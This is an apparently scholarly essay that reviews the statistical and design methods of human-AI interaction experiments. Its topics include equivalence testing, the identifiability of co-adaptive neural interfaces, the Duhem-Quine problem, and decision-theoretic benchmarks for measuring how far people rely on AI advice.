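The first experiment supports the theory better than its P values alone could, because both intervals stay within about 0.05 of the prediction. Both results would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1. However, the printed statistics are consistent with 40 observations, which suggests that the tests treated each person's two trials as if they came from two people. If a person's trials resemble each other, the intervals are too narrow. In the worst case, the interval for the copying machine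 would extend 0.054 to each side instead of 0.037, and the result would still pass the equivalence test.

The third experiment, whose printed values are consistent with only ten observations, provides weaker evidence. Its interval extends almost halfway from the machine's optimum back to the Stackelberg equilibrium. Its average missed the prediction by 0.044, compared with 0.026 in the second experiment. Only the second experiment's miss was significant, because its standard error was half as large. But relative to the distance from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the predicted endpoint, the second experiment's miss was larger, at about a third of that distance compared with about a fifth in the third experiment. Which result agrees better with the theory therefore depends on which scale matters, and P values can't determine that.

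The results in all four rows rule out the main alternative, the other equilibrium. The observed averages lie 4.9 to 26.9 standard errors from it. This is the strongest part of the evidence, and 20 people per experiment were more than enough to establish it.

### Many tests on one set of data

The supplement lists 44 tests. If all 44 hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, testing each at the 0.05 level would give about a 90 percent chance of rejecting at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001 here.

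Correcting for multiple tests makes a theory easier to confirm when a non-significant result counts as success. At a threshold of 0.001, the second experiment's miss (P = 0.02) is no longer significant, and neither are the misses in the third experiment's final slopes (P = 0.01). The theory would look better only because the researchers had run more tests. Equivalence tests avoid this problem because a stricter threshold makes them harder to pass. Researchers who claim success only if every prediction passes need no correction, since each extra test can only make success less likely. A claim that "actions or policies" converged is more lenient, because the theory can succeed in either of two ways in each experiment.

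The 44 tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Eight have a $t$ value of zero or infinity because they compare a constant with a prediction. For example, one test checks whether the machine's starting slope equals 1, the value the software gave it. With the copying machine, the test of the person's action and the test of the machine's action are the same test.

### Averages that fit nobody

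A group average can match an equilibrium that no member of the group plays. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to play each hand at random a third of the time. If a third of the players always choose rock, a third paper and a third scissors, the group's frequencies match the equilibrium even though every player is completely predictable. Players do sometimes settle on one hand. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites work in which macaques faced computers programmed to play the equilibrium, and ended up playing the same hand over 90 percent of the time. This didn't hurt their results, because every hand does equally well against such an opponent.

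In the cursor game, Chasnov and colleagues reduced each trial to the participant's median position, then averaged the medians across trials. A participant who spent 21 seconds at −0.2 and 19 seconds at 0.2 would be recorded at −0.2. Across trials with the copying machine, the average was within 0.013 of the predicted 0.2, but the printed statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the medians follow a bell curve, only about a third of them were within 0.05 of the prediction, and about one in twenty was on the wrong side of the window's centre.

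The results at intermediate adaptation rates are harder to interpret. At their middle rate, Isa and colleagues found a median action close to the midpoint between the two equilibria. Everyone may have settled near that midpoint, as a theory of gradual adjustment would predict, or some people may have gone to one equilibrium and some to the other. A plot with one point per person would distinguish these cases.

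### Sample sizes, and what many trials can add

Small samples are normal in this field. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) examined papers published from 2019 to 2023 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Among papers that reported usable effect sizes, the median sample was 50 people for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons of the same people under different conditions. These figures were extracted by a language model, which was checked against 25 papers that a researcher had coded by hand. The model missed about a third of the relevant effect sizes, but the values it extracted were all correct. It was less reliable on sample sizes, so the medians are approximate.

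For comparisons between groups, a medium effect in these papers was 0.44 standard deviations. A study with 25 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The true effect, and therefore the power, may be smaller, because significant results are easier to publish and small studies reach significance mostly when they overestimate the effect. Few researchers seem to check their study's power. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis.

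Defenders of small samples can reply that many trials per person make up for few people. They are partly right. If $n$ people play $k$ trials each, the standard error of the group average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread between people's true averages and $\sigma_w$ the spread between one person's trials. In the invented example, suppose that the standard deviation of 0.2 combines a spread of 0.1 between people with one of about 0.17 between trials. Ten trials per person then lower the standard error from 0.045 to about 0.025, and a correct theory passes the equivalence test over 95 percent of the time instead of 40. But no number of trials can bring the standard error below 0.022, because 20 people remain a sample of 20.

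Repeated trials also let researchers test the theory on each person separately. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* came close to this with 20 people and a robot that assisted their wrist movements. Each person completed five two-minute trials with assistance, alternating with five one-minute trials without it. The researchers estimated each person's cost function during play and checked whether the estimates for the same person settled at the same value each time. The estimates they plot, which come from one participant, levelled off after about 20 seconds.

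A study with few participants and many trials each can show convincingly that a pattern exists in those people. It shows less about how common the pattern is. If all 20 participants show it, the share in the population could still be as low as about 86 percent. The cursor game has only two trials per person at each adaptation rate, so this defense of small samples gives it little support.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

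Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers and finding that almost none were preregistered and fewer than 10 percent had open data. These figures are one practitioner's impression, not the results of a systematic survey. Chasnov and colleagues did put the data and analysis scripts for the cursor game in a public repository.

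The two cursor studies show why the plan should specify the time window for analysis. In the second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues took the median over the whole 20-second trial, which includes the participant's initial search. Isa and colleagues used only the last five seconds. Both choices are reasonable, but trying both and reporting the one closer to equilibrium biases the result. For a point prediction, the plan should also state the equivalence margin and which outcomes must match. Preregistration would not have narrowed the third experiment's interval, however.

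### Comparing theories by how well they predict

Another approach is to test which theory best predicts new data. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* compares models of how people play against an opponent, from simple learning rules to a model in which players estimate how many steps ahead the opponent is reasoning. A model with more adjustable parameters usually fits the data at hand better, even if it is only fitting noise. Researchers can correct for this by fitting each model to data from some participants and scoring its predictions for the rest.

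The equilibria in the cursor game follow from the cost functions, with no parameters to fit, so all the data can be used to test them. One common measure of predictive error is the average squared distance between prediction and observation. In the last round of the second experiment, the reported statistics imply that this error was about 40 percent lower for the predicted endpoint than for the Stackelberg equilibrium. The theory therefore predicted participants' actions better than the alternative did, even though it failed its significance test.

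The simulated person reproduced the shift between equilibria in the first experiment, but the published code sets this person's speed of adjustment to an assumed value. A stricter test would estimate the speed from half of the participants and use it to predict the behavior of the other half.

A flexible model can also show how much a theory leaves unexplained. Prolific, the recruitment website, lists a study in which Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths trained neural networks on people's choices in more than 2,400 small games. According to the listing, the networks predicted choices more accurately than existing theories. When a network outperforms the theories in this way, people's choices contain regularities that the theories miss, even if a small study finds no significant deviation from equilibrium.

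## Identification: which explanations the data can tell apart

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two explanations that predict the same observations. Data identify an explanation if a large enough sample would rule out all the others. Experiments on human-AI interaction often can't do this, because researchers see only people's actions and have to infer the goals, beliefs and learning rules behind them.

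### What a failed prediction refutes

The hypothesis $H$ of a theory of behaviour predicts an observation $C$ in a laboratory only once the researcher adds auxiliary assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ about the people and equipment in it. The economist Vernon Smith describes the consequence of relying on these assumptions in *Method in Experiment* (2002).

1. $H$ and all the auxiliary assumptions together imply $C$.
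2. The researcher observes something other than $C$.
3. So $H$ or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, and logic alone can't determine which.

When a prediction fails, either the theory or an assumption about the experiment may be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, and economists call it the joint-hypothesis problem. When an economics experiment contradicts a theory, the theory's defenders usually blame low pay, unsophisticated participants, too little time to learn or unclear instructions. Comprehension questions only partly address the complaint about instructions because, as Smith points out, participants pass them by giving the answers the experimenter wants.

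A failed prediction still counts against the theory, and it counts more when the researcher is more confident in the auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a researcher thinks a theory is 50 percent likely to be true, is independently 90 percent sure of the auxiliary assumptions, and expects the prediction to fail if either is wrong. A failure then lowers the theory's probability to about 9 percent. If the researcher is only 60 percent sure of the auxiliary assumptions, the same failure lowers the theory's probability to about 29 percent.

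Smith argues that raising the pay does not settle whether the theory is wrong. If people still depart from the equilibrium, a critic can always ask for higher pay, so no result could refute the theory. If they play the equilibrium, the result depends on a pay level that isn't part of the theory. Smith calls it "something of a minor scandal" that economists complain about low payoffs when their own models predict the same optimum at any payoff.

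This dilemma seems too pessimistic to me as a matter of evidence, though it is right as a matter of logic.

If the critic is right, higher pay will move behaviour towards the equilibrium. If a tenfold rise in pay changes nothing, the complaint is harder to believe, even if nobody can strictly rule it out. Smith recommends running such experiments and suggests that theorists model the mental effort of finding the best action, which higher pay would offset.

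A successful prediction is ambiguous too, because a rival theory may imply the same observation. Smith's example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each of $N$ bidders learns privately what the item is worth to them, $v$, and chooses a bid $b$. In one theory, bidders dislike risk and maximise

$$(v-b)^{r}\,G(b),$$

where $G(b)$ is the probability of winning and a smaller $r$ means a stronger dislike of risk. This theory predicts that people bid a constant fraction of the item's value, $(N-1)/(N-1+r)$. With four bidders and $r=0.5$, the fraction is about 86 percent. Laboratory bids fit such straight lines well.

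But a bidder who doesn't mind risk and is too pessimistic about winning would maximise

$$(v-b)\,G(b)^{1/r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, this bidder treats a one-in-two chance as one in four. The second expression is the first raised to the power $1/r$, so the same bid maximizes both. Bids from these auctions therefore could not separate dislike of risk from pessimism, however many auctions were run. A researcher would need another kind of data, such as the bidders' own estimates of their chances.

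### Paying people to pursue a goal

Experimental economists try to control what participants want by paying them according to a schedule that the experimenter chooses. This method is called induced value. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that laboratory studies of "suitably motivated" people can help to develop and verify theories of the wider economy. By 1982 he had listed four conditions for the payments to work:

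- **Nonsatiation:** people always prefer more of the reward to less.
- **Saliency:** the reward depends on what participants do, and they understand how. A fee for showing up is not salient.
- **Dominance:** the reward outweighs other costs and benefits of acting, such as boredom or mental effort.
- **Privacy:** participants know only their own payoffs, so they can't act on envy or concern for others.

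The cursor game combined an instruction with flat pay, which does not meet the saliency condition. Any motive to keep the rectangle small had to come from the instruction or from the task itself. Participants saw only their own cost, which satisfies privacy. It is unclear whether their wish to do well outweighed the effort of searching, and this matters most for small misses. In the second experiment, the average miss made the rectangle only about 0.3 percent taller than the best available, so the miss could reflect the limits of eyesight or patience.

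Flat pay is less of a problem where the game's predictions held. People who ignored the instruction would probably not have settled near one equilibrium with a fixed machine and near the other with a copying one. A bonus for a smaller rectangle would tie pay to performance, but the bonus would barely change near the best position, so the extra money might still not justify the effort of finding that position.

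### Using computer players to separate motives

An experimenter can also remove a motive by changing who the other players are. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pool. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each, and the experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with 20 dollars.

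People who contribute in public goods games may care about the other players, hope for something in return, or not understand that contributing loses them money. Contributions alone can't separate these explanations. March credits Houser and Kurzban (2002) with a design that can separate them, in which people play with computer players whose contributions are copied from an earlier experiment. Participants can't influence these contributions, so they have no reason to contribute in the hope of a return, and they have little reason to be generous if nobody else receives the computers' earnings.

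Studies of this kind repeatedly find that contributions are about 50 percent lower with computer players, which suggests that confusion accounts for about half of the contributions in ordinary games. This estimate assumes that people are equally confused in both versions and that no social motive remains when the other players are computers. If hearing that the other players are programs makes the incentives clearer, for example, the estimate would be too low. March notes that people could still be generous towards the experimenter, who keeps the computers' earnings, and says that researchers have largely ignored this motive.

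Later studies by Ferraro and Vossler and by Yamakawa and Okano reduced the effect of confusion by simplifying the game and its instructions. This supports the idea that much of the remaining giving comes from confusion, since generosity towards the experimenter should not depend on how clear the instructions are. It also means that the figure of one half depends on the version of the game.

Akiyama and colleagues (2017) used the same approach to study price bubbles. In experimental asset markets, people often trade at prices far from what the asset will pay out, perhaps because they misjudge its value or because they are unsure what other traders will do. March reports that mispricing fell by half when a single person traded with computer players and knew these players followed the equilibrium strategy. This suggests uncertainty about other traders causes much of the mispricing.

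### Learning in a closed loop

Computer players with preset choices make motives easier to separate because they don't react to the participant. But when the machine learns, its behaviour and the person's depend on each other. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied such a loop with 14 people who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles, in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

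Participants followed a moving target with a cursor in 16 five-minute trials. An array of 64 electrodes recorded their muscle activity, and a program called a decoder multiplied the signals by a set of weights to produce the cursor's velocity. The weights were random at first, so participants had little control. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which weights would have been best for the preceding 20 seconds and moved the decoder's weights part of the way towards them. A slow decoder moved 25 percent of the way, and a fast one moved 75 percent.

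The "best" weights minimised the tracking error plus a penalty on large weights. The game-theoretic model gives the person a similar cost. In place of a decoder, the person has an encoder, a set of weights that turns what they see into muscle activity. Reduced to one number each, $D$ for the decoder and $E$ for the encoder, the costs are

$$c_D=(DE-1)^2+\lambda_D D^2,\qquad c_E=(DE-1)^2+\lambda_E E^2,$$

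where tracking is perfect when $DE=1$, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_E$ set the penalties. At a Nash equilibrium, both derivatives are zero:

$$E(DE-1)+\lambda_D D=0,\qquad D(DE-1)+\lambda_E E=0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $D$ and the second by $E$ and then subtracting gives $\lambda_D D^2=\lambda_E E^2$. A higher penalty on the decoder therefore shifts work to the person. For example, if $\lambda_E=0.01$ and $\lambda_D$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the decoder's weight falls from about 1 to 0.55 and the person's rises from about 1 to 1.75. But $DE$ falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, so tracking gets only slightly worse.

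The experimental results broadly matched this pattern. With the higher penalty, the decoder's weights were smaller, the estimated encoder weights were larger, and the improvement in tracking did not differ significantly. In the model, learning rates also affect whether the pair stabilizes, and participants improved more with the slow decoder than with the fast one.

Some results fit the model less well. The cursor moved faster under the lower penalty, which the model doesn't represent, and some participants seemed to use the stronger decoder to save effort while others used it to gain speed. The decoder's starting weights had only subtle effects on where the pair ended up, although under the model they could lead people to reverse their muscle responses. Madduri acknowledges that people's costs may differ from the model's.

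### What the estimated encoder reveals

Nobody can observe an encoder directly. For each 20-second window, the researchers estimated it by linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict muscle activity from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors. Cursor velocities reconstructed from these estimates matched the real ones fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.75. (An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect match.)

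Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that these estimates do not, in general, identify the person's own policy. The proof uses two hypothetical people who behave differently but have identical estimates. In a one-dimensional version, each person responds to an error $x$ with muscle activity $gx$. The first person's $g$ is always 1, while the second person's is 1.5 for the first half of the window and 0.5 for the second. If the errors are equally large in both halves, the regression estimates $g$ as 1 for both people.

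This construction shows that an estimate can stay constant while the person changes. But Madduri and colleagues inferred from changing estimates that people had adapted. Challenging that inference requires an example in which the person follows one fixed rule but the estimates change. Waggoner says this can happen because a changing decoder puts the person in different situations, but the formal construction does not demonstrate it.

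If a person's responses were exactly proportional to what they see, apart from unrelated noise, the regression would find the same weights in large samples whatever the situations, as long as they varied enough. Real responses are unlikely to be so simple. Suppose a person's muscle activity equals the error up to 1 and then stays at 1, because the muscle can do no more. When errors are 2 in either direction, the regression estimates a weight of 0.5. When a better decoder has reduced them to 1, it estimates a weight of 1. The estimate doubles even though the person follows the same rule throughout.

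Reaction time could cause a similar problem, since people respond slightly after they see something, but the regression matches muscle activity with what is on the screen at the same moment. How much any of this affected the results depends on how far participants' responses departed from the linear model, which the encoder estimates alone can't show.

Other evidence that people learned does not depend on the encoder. Participants tracked the target better in the second block of eight trials than in the first, both midway through trials and at the end of them. Practice is the natural explanation, because the two blocks used the same decoder conditions and the decoder started afresh in every trial, so it could not have carried improvement over. The evidence is weaker for the more specific claim that people traded effort against error as the model's cost function describes.

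Waggoner concludes that claims about predicting or shaping behaviour should refer to the person and decoder together. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants better tracking, but it is less satisfactory for rehabilitation. Samuel Burden, one of the senior researchers, described this use to Gillam (2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*), suggesting that an interface could elicit muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. A therapist would also want to know whether the patient had learned something that would last without the decoder.

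As one remedy, Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder. These probes would move the cursor in ways that the person did not cause, and the researcher could measure how the person responds. Since the changes are random, a consistent relationship between them and later muscle activity must come from the person's response. The probes would have to be large enough to detect but small enough not to disrupt the learning under study. Fitting a straight line to a curved response could still mislead the researcher. Waggoner also suggests modelling the person's hidden state explicitly and running longer trials with fewer decoder restarts.

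The existing design allows a partial check without any probes. Each participant had only two sets of starting weights, and the decoder kept them for roughly the first 20 seconds of a trial. Comparing those opening periods across trials with the same starting weights would hold the decoder constant, so a systematic change in the estimated encoder would be hard to attribute to the decoder. The check would cover learning between trials but not within them, and it would use the period when participants had the least control.

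### Prescribed and inferred goals

If researchers prescribe a goal and people adopt it, they can test how well people pursue it. To infer the goal from behaviour instead, researchers have to assume something about how well people pursue it, because a large tracking error could otherwise mean either that a person doesn't mind errors or that they are bad at correcting them.

The wrist-robot study, *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, takes the second approach. Its robot models the person as minimising a weighted sum of position error, velocity error and effort, and estimates the weights that best explain their recent movements. The researchers set the effort weight to 1. They had to fix some scale because doubling every weight would leave the person's best action unchanged. The position weight therefore measures how much a person cares about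 position errors relative to effort.

To check the method, the researchers changed the goal in a known direction by telling ten participants when to track the target actively and when to be passive. The estimated position weight changed accordingly, rising to a plateau within about 15 seconds of active tracking and falling close to zero when participants were passive. The velocity weight did not differ significantly between the two phases, so the check supports only part of the inferred cost function.

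Another experiment makes it harder to interpret the position weight as a stable preference. Twenty participants worked with the robot at four levels of assistance, and their estimated position weights generally fell as assistance rose. In the model, more assistance should change how hard people work, but not how much they care about errors relative to effort. Either participants' goals changed with the level of assistance, or the estimate also reflected something else, such as a tendency to let the robot do the work.

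The researchers describe the result as a shift in an "apparent Nash equilibrium" and acknowledge that people's control strategy may differ significantly from the algorithm. The estimate can still be useful for adjusting assistance. In an earlier experiment, about 74 percent of its variation was between people rather than between one person's trials. Participants kept roughly the same ranking at the three lower levels of assistance, but the ranking at the highest level did not match the others.

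Perfect performance creates another difficulty, because someone who makes no errors gives no sign of how hard they would work to correct one. The researchers note that some earlier methods could not estimate this effort from error-free performance. They report that their own method, which plans over a limited period ahead, avoids the problem.

### Telling learning rules apart

Even when researchers know the payoffs, different learning rules can lead to the same equilibrium. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) compared two such rules. Q-learning uses estimates of each action's value, while policy-gradient learning adjusts the probability of each action directly, according to the rewards that follow, without those estimates.

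Pairs of people sat side by side, each pushing a handle forward against a resisting force. The researchers made the force on each person depend on how far left or right both handles were, in a way that reproduced the payoffs of classic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the Nash equilibrium was at one corner of the space of possible positions. Each block had 40 trials, and players could learn about the payoffs only by feeling the force.

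The researchers first divided each person's positions into two halves, as if the person had chosen between two options. Both learning rules explained these simplified choices equally well. Average positions did not distinguish the rules either. In the prisoner's dilemma, people's average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.7, toward the equilibrium of 1, and policy-gradient learning could reproduce this.

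The full spread of positions was more informative. Policy-gradient learners gathered at the edges and corners, while people's positions became gradually denser towards the equilibrium. Ordinary Q-learning spread its actions too evenly. A version of Q-learning with an added penalty for departing from its average behaviour matched people best.

This result favours one of the four models that Lindig-León and colleagues compared, but it doesn't show that people use Q-learning. The added cost may matter most, and another rule that similarly discourages change might fit as well. Lindig-León and colleagues also fitted the models to the participants' behaviour, so predicting the positions of new pairs would be a harder test.

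The choice of game also limits what we can learn from the data. In the symmetric version of matching pennies, one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, so the equilibrium is to choose at random. People who knew nothing about the payoffs already did this at the start, and they showed no visible learning over the 40 trials. In the asymmetric version, the equilibrium required one player to favour one side, and that player's average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.8, as predicted.

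## The rational benchmark: when a study can call a choice mistaken

Researchers have concluded from many experiments on human-AI interaction that participants trusted an AI too much or ignored good advice. Such a conclusion needs a standard for what participants should have done. The cost function provided one in the cursor game. The standard is harder to state for decisions under uncertainty, because a good choice can turn out badly.

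### A decision problem and its best answer

Hullman and colleagues take their definition of a decision problem from statistical decision theory. It has five parts:

- an uncertain state $\theta$, such as whether a flight will be late
- a signal $v$, which is the information that the person sees, such as an AI's prediction
- a joint distribution $\pi(v,\theta)$, which gives the probability of each combination of signal and state
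- a set of actions $a$
- a scoring rule $S(a,\theta)$, which gives a score for each action in each state

A rational agent first uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is, given the signal:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{\pi(v,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(v,\theta')}.$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta).$$

The rational benchmark is the average score that this agent would earn with the information participants received.

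In the flight-booking example from Hullman and colleagues, the person earns or loses these amounts in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

In an invented example, 20 percent of flights are late, and the AI predicts correctly for 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. Out of 100 flights, it gives warnings for 16 of the 20 late ones and 16 of the 80 punctual ones. A flight with a warning therefore has a 50 percent chance of being late, even though the AI is 80 percent accurate. After a warning, booking earns −0.25 on average and not booking earns 0.15, so the person should not book. Without a warning, the chance of a late flight is only about 6 percent, and booking earns 0.41 on average.

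Half of the flights that this person turns down leave on time, and each of those costs the person 50 cents. Turning them down was still right, because the person knew nothing that could distinguish them from the late ones. A researcher who judged each choice by whether the flight left on time would wrongly count 16 mistakes.

Without the AI, the best policy is to book every flight, which earns 20 cents on average, while the benchmark with the AI is about 33 cents. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as this kind of difference, the improvement a signal allows if the person uses it optimally, so real people may gain less.

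### What participants have to know

The best choice depends on the share of flights that are late. If 10 percent are late, a warning means a 31 percent chance of a late flight, and the person should book anyway. Above about 12 percent, the person should not book after a warning. Participants who don't know the rate can't tell whether to heed the warnings, however well they reason.

Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if a rational agent could have found the best choice from what participants were told. They imagine a study that tells participants the AI's accuracy but not how often flights are late. In this study, explanations of the AI's predictions make participants follow incorrect advice more often, and its researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. The study doesn't support that conclusion because it never gave participants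 the information they needed to decide when to follow the AI.

In this imagined study, participants also see the model's confidence in each prediction. They need the probability that the particular prediction is correct, and a confidence score can be accurate on average yet misleading about that. In the invented example, the AI could report 80 percent confidence on every flight and be right 80 percent of the time overall, although its warnings are right half the time and its other predictions 94 percent of the time.

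When a study supplies enough information, researchers can ask where a loss came from. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources, which the flight example can illustrate. A participant who wrongly believes that 10 percent of flights are late will book after a warning and lose an average of 40 cents compared with the best choice (prior loss). Another may misread the display (receiver loss), and a third may take "80 percent accurate" to mean that a warning makes a late flight 80 percent likely (updating loss). Someone who correctly puts the chance at 50 percent may still book, forgetting that a late flight costs more than a punctual one earns (optimisation loss).

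Not booking is best at both 50 and 80 percent, so the updating error does no harm here. An experiment that recorded only bookings would not detect the error, which is one reason to ask participants for probabilities as well.

Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. If both kinds of error cost the same, a person should book whenever the chance of a late flight is below 50 percent. Under the payoffs in the table, the threshold is about 36 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 40 percent should therefore book under the first rule but not the second. If researchers pay by one rule and judge by the other, they will count some choices as mistakes that were correct under the rule they paid by.

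Full information doesn't guarantee a useful experiment. Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined study of election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election, but their votes don't affect the result. Adding a cost for voting and explaining the simulation would make the problem well defined. But then the best choice would be never to vote, so the share who voted would measure confusion.

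### How often studies meet the standard

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, against this standard. In 39, the task had a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of the 10 did so only in some conditions. Twenty-five gave too little information, and four didn't report enough to tell.

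Only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 25 did not. Some studies also gave participants information that was wrong for the task, most often by stating the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showing them cases on which its accuracy was different.

Two of the paper's three authors split the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many studies had only one coder, and both coders advocated the standard. The sample also predates the spread of chatbots. Still, 25 of the 39 studies fall short, so a few disputed classifications would not change the result much.

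### Two objections

Real travellers seldom know how often flights are late, so giving participants the rate may make a study less realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that withholding the rate doesn't recreate the traveller's situation. Travellers have their own goals and beliefs, while participants have to guess what the researcher has in mind. Researchers who score those guesses are partly measuring how well participants' prior beliefs happen to match the dataset.

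This reply works against claims of bias, but I think it leaves room for a different kind of study. An airline may want to know how much money its customers lose by using its prediction tool badly, whether the cause is poor reasoning or ignorance of the rate. A study of real customers and a realistic mix of flights could measure that loss without telling them the rate, though it couldn't show that poor reasoning caused the loss.

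Researchers can also take people's outside knowledge into account by asking for their own prediction before showing them the AI's. The benchmark is then the best use of both predictions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) develops this approach.

The other objection is that researchers may want to describe behaviour without judging it. Hullman and colleagues accept this. A randomised study can show that an AI raised accuracy even if nobody told participants the rate or the scoring rule. They also don't assume that people reason like the rational agent, which they use only as a standard of comparison. But the objection doesn't apply to the 39 studies in their audit, because all of them judged participants' behaviour.

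### Why agreement with a correct AI is a poor measure

Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the flight example, a rational person follows the AI on all 100 flights, including the 20 where it is wrong. By that definition, this person over-relies on the AI on those 20 flights, even though no other policy would earn more on average.

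The definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Guo and colleagues point out that people with an AI's help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers look for the cause, they mostly find people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance from behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which doesn't show how the advice contributed. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched after seeing its advice. People may agree with the AI often only because they reach the same answers independently, and switching can make a decision better or worse.

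The review found three ways of classifying the same behaviour. They disagree even about simple cases:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
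| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not classified | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, the error in the first row counts as a result of the AI's influence, although the person had already made it. The appropriateness view leaves such cases out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer whether a person relied on the advice when it agrees with their first answer. This is also why participants in 20 of the 22 experiments gave an answer before seeing the AI's.

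Leaving out the cases of agreement removes one problem, but in all three views the assessment of reliance still depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Someone who follows advice that was likely to be right but turns out wrong therefore looks the same as someone who carelessly follows bad advice.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the measures mostly come from studies in which an AI predicts a label and the person accepts or rejects it. They fit less well when someone rewrites half of a paragraph drafted by a language model, because that person has accepted part of the draft and rejected the rest.

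### How often people follow the AI, and when

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer. They then split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them, visible features of the question imply that the AI has an 80 percent chance of being right. On the other 40, its chance is only 30 percent. Always following the AI gets 60 questions right on average, and always keeping one's own answer gets 40. The baseline is the better of these, 60. A rational agent follows the AI on the first 60 questions, keeps its own answer on the other 40, and gets 76 right on average.

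A participant who follows the AI on 70 questions, 50 where it is strong and 20 where it is weak, gets 62 right, 14 below the benchmark. To split that loss, Guo and colleagues ask how well a rational agent would do if it also had to follow the AI on exactly 70 questions. It would choose all 60 where the AI is strong and only 10 where it is weak, and get 72 right. So relying on the AI too often accounts for 4 of the 14 lost answers, and relying on it in the wrong places accounts for the other 10. A warning to trust the AI less could recover at most the first 4.

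Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants did better with this help than they or the AI could alone, but remained well below the benchmark. They followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this accounted for little of the shortfall, most of which came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

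The benchmark can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding the effect it was designed to detect. In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than people that even a rational agent would have gained little from the human's answers. The study was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and an AI can do better together.

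A third reanalysis used data from a study in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Fogliato and colleagues had found that people performed similarly whether they made a prediction before seeing the AI's or saw the AI's straight away. Relative to the benchmark, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

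When nearly every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, these estimates exaggerate how much people could have gained. Researchers then can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on cases of that kind, and the main analysis treats the observed cases as the only possible ones, so its rational agent in effect knows the answers. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that it supports their conclusions. The method requires a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover people who average their own estimate with the AI's.

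### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

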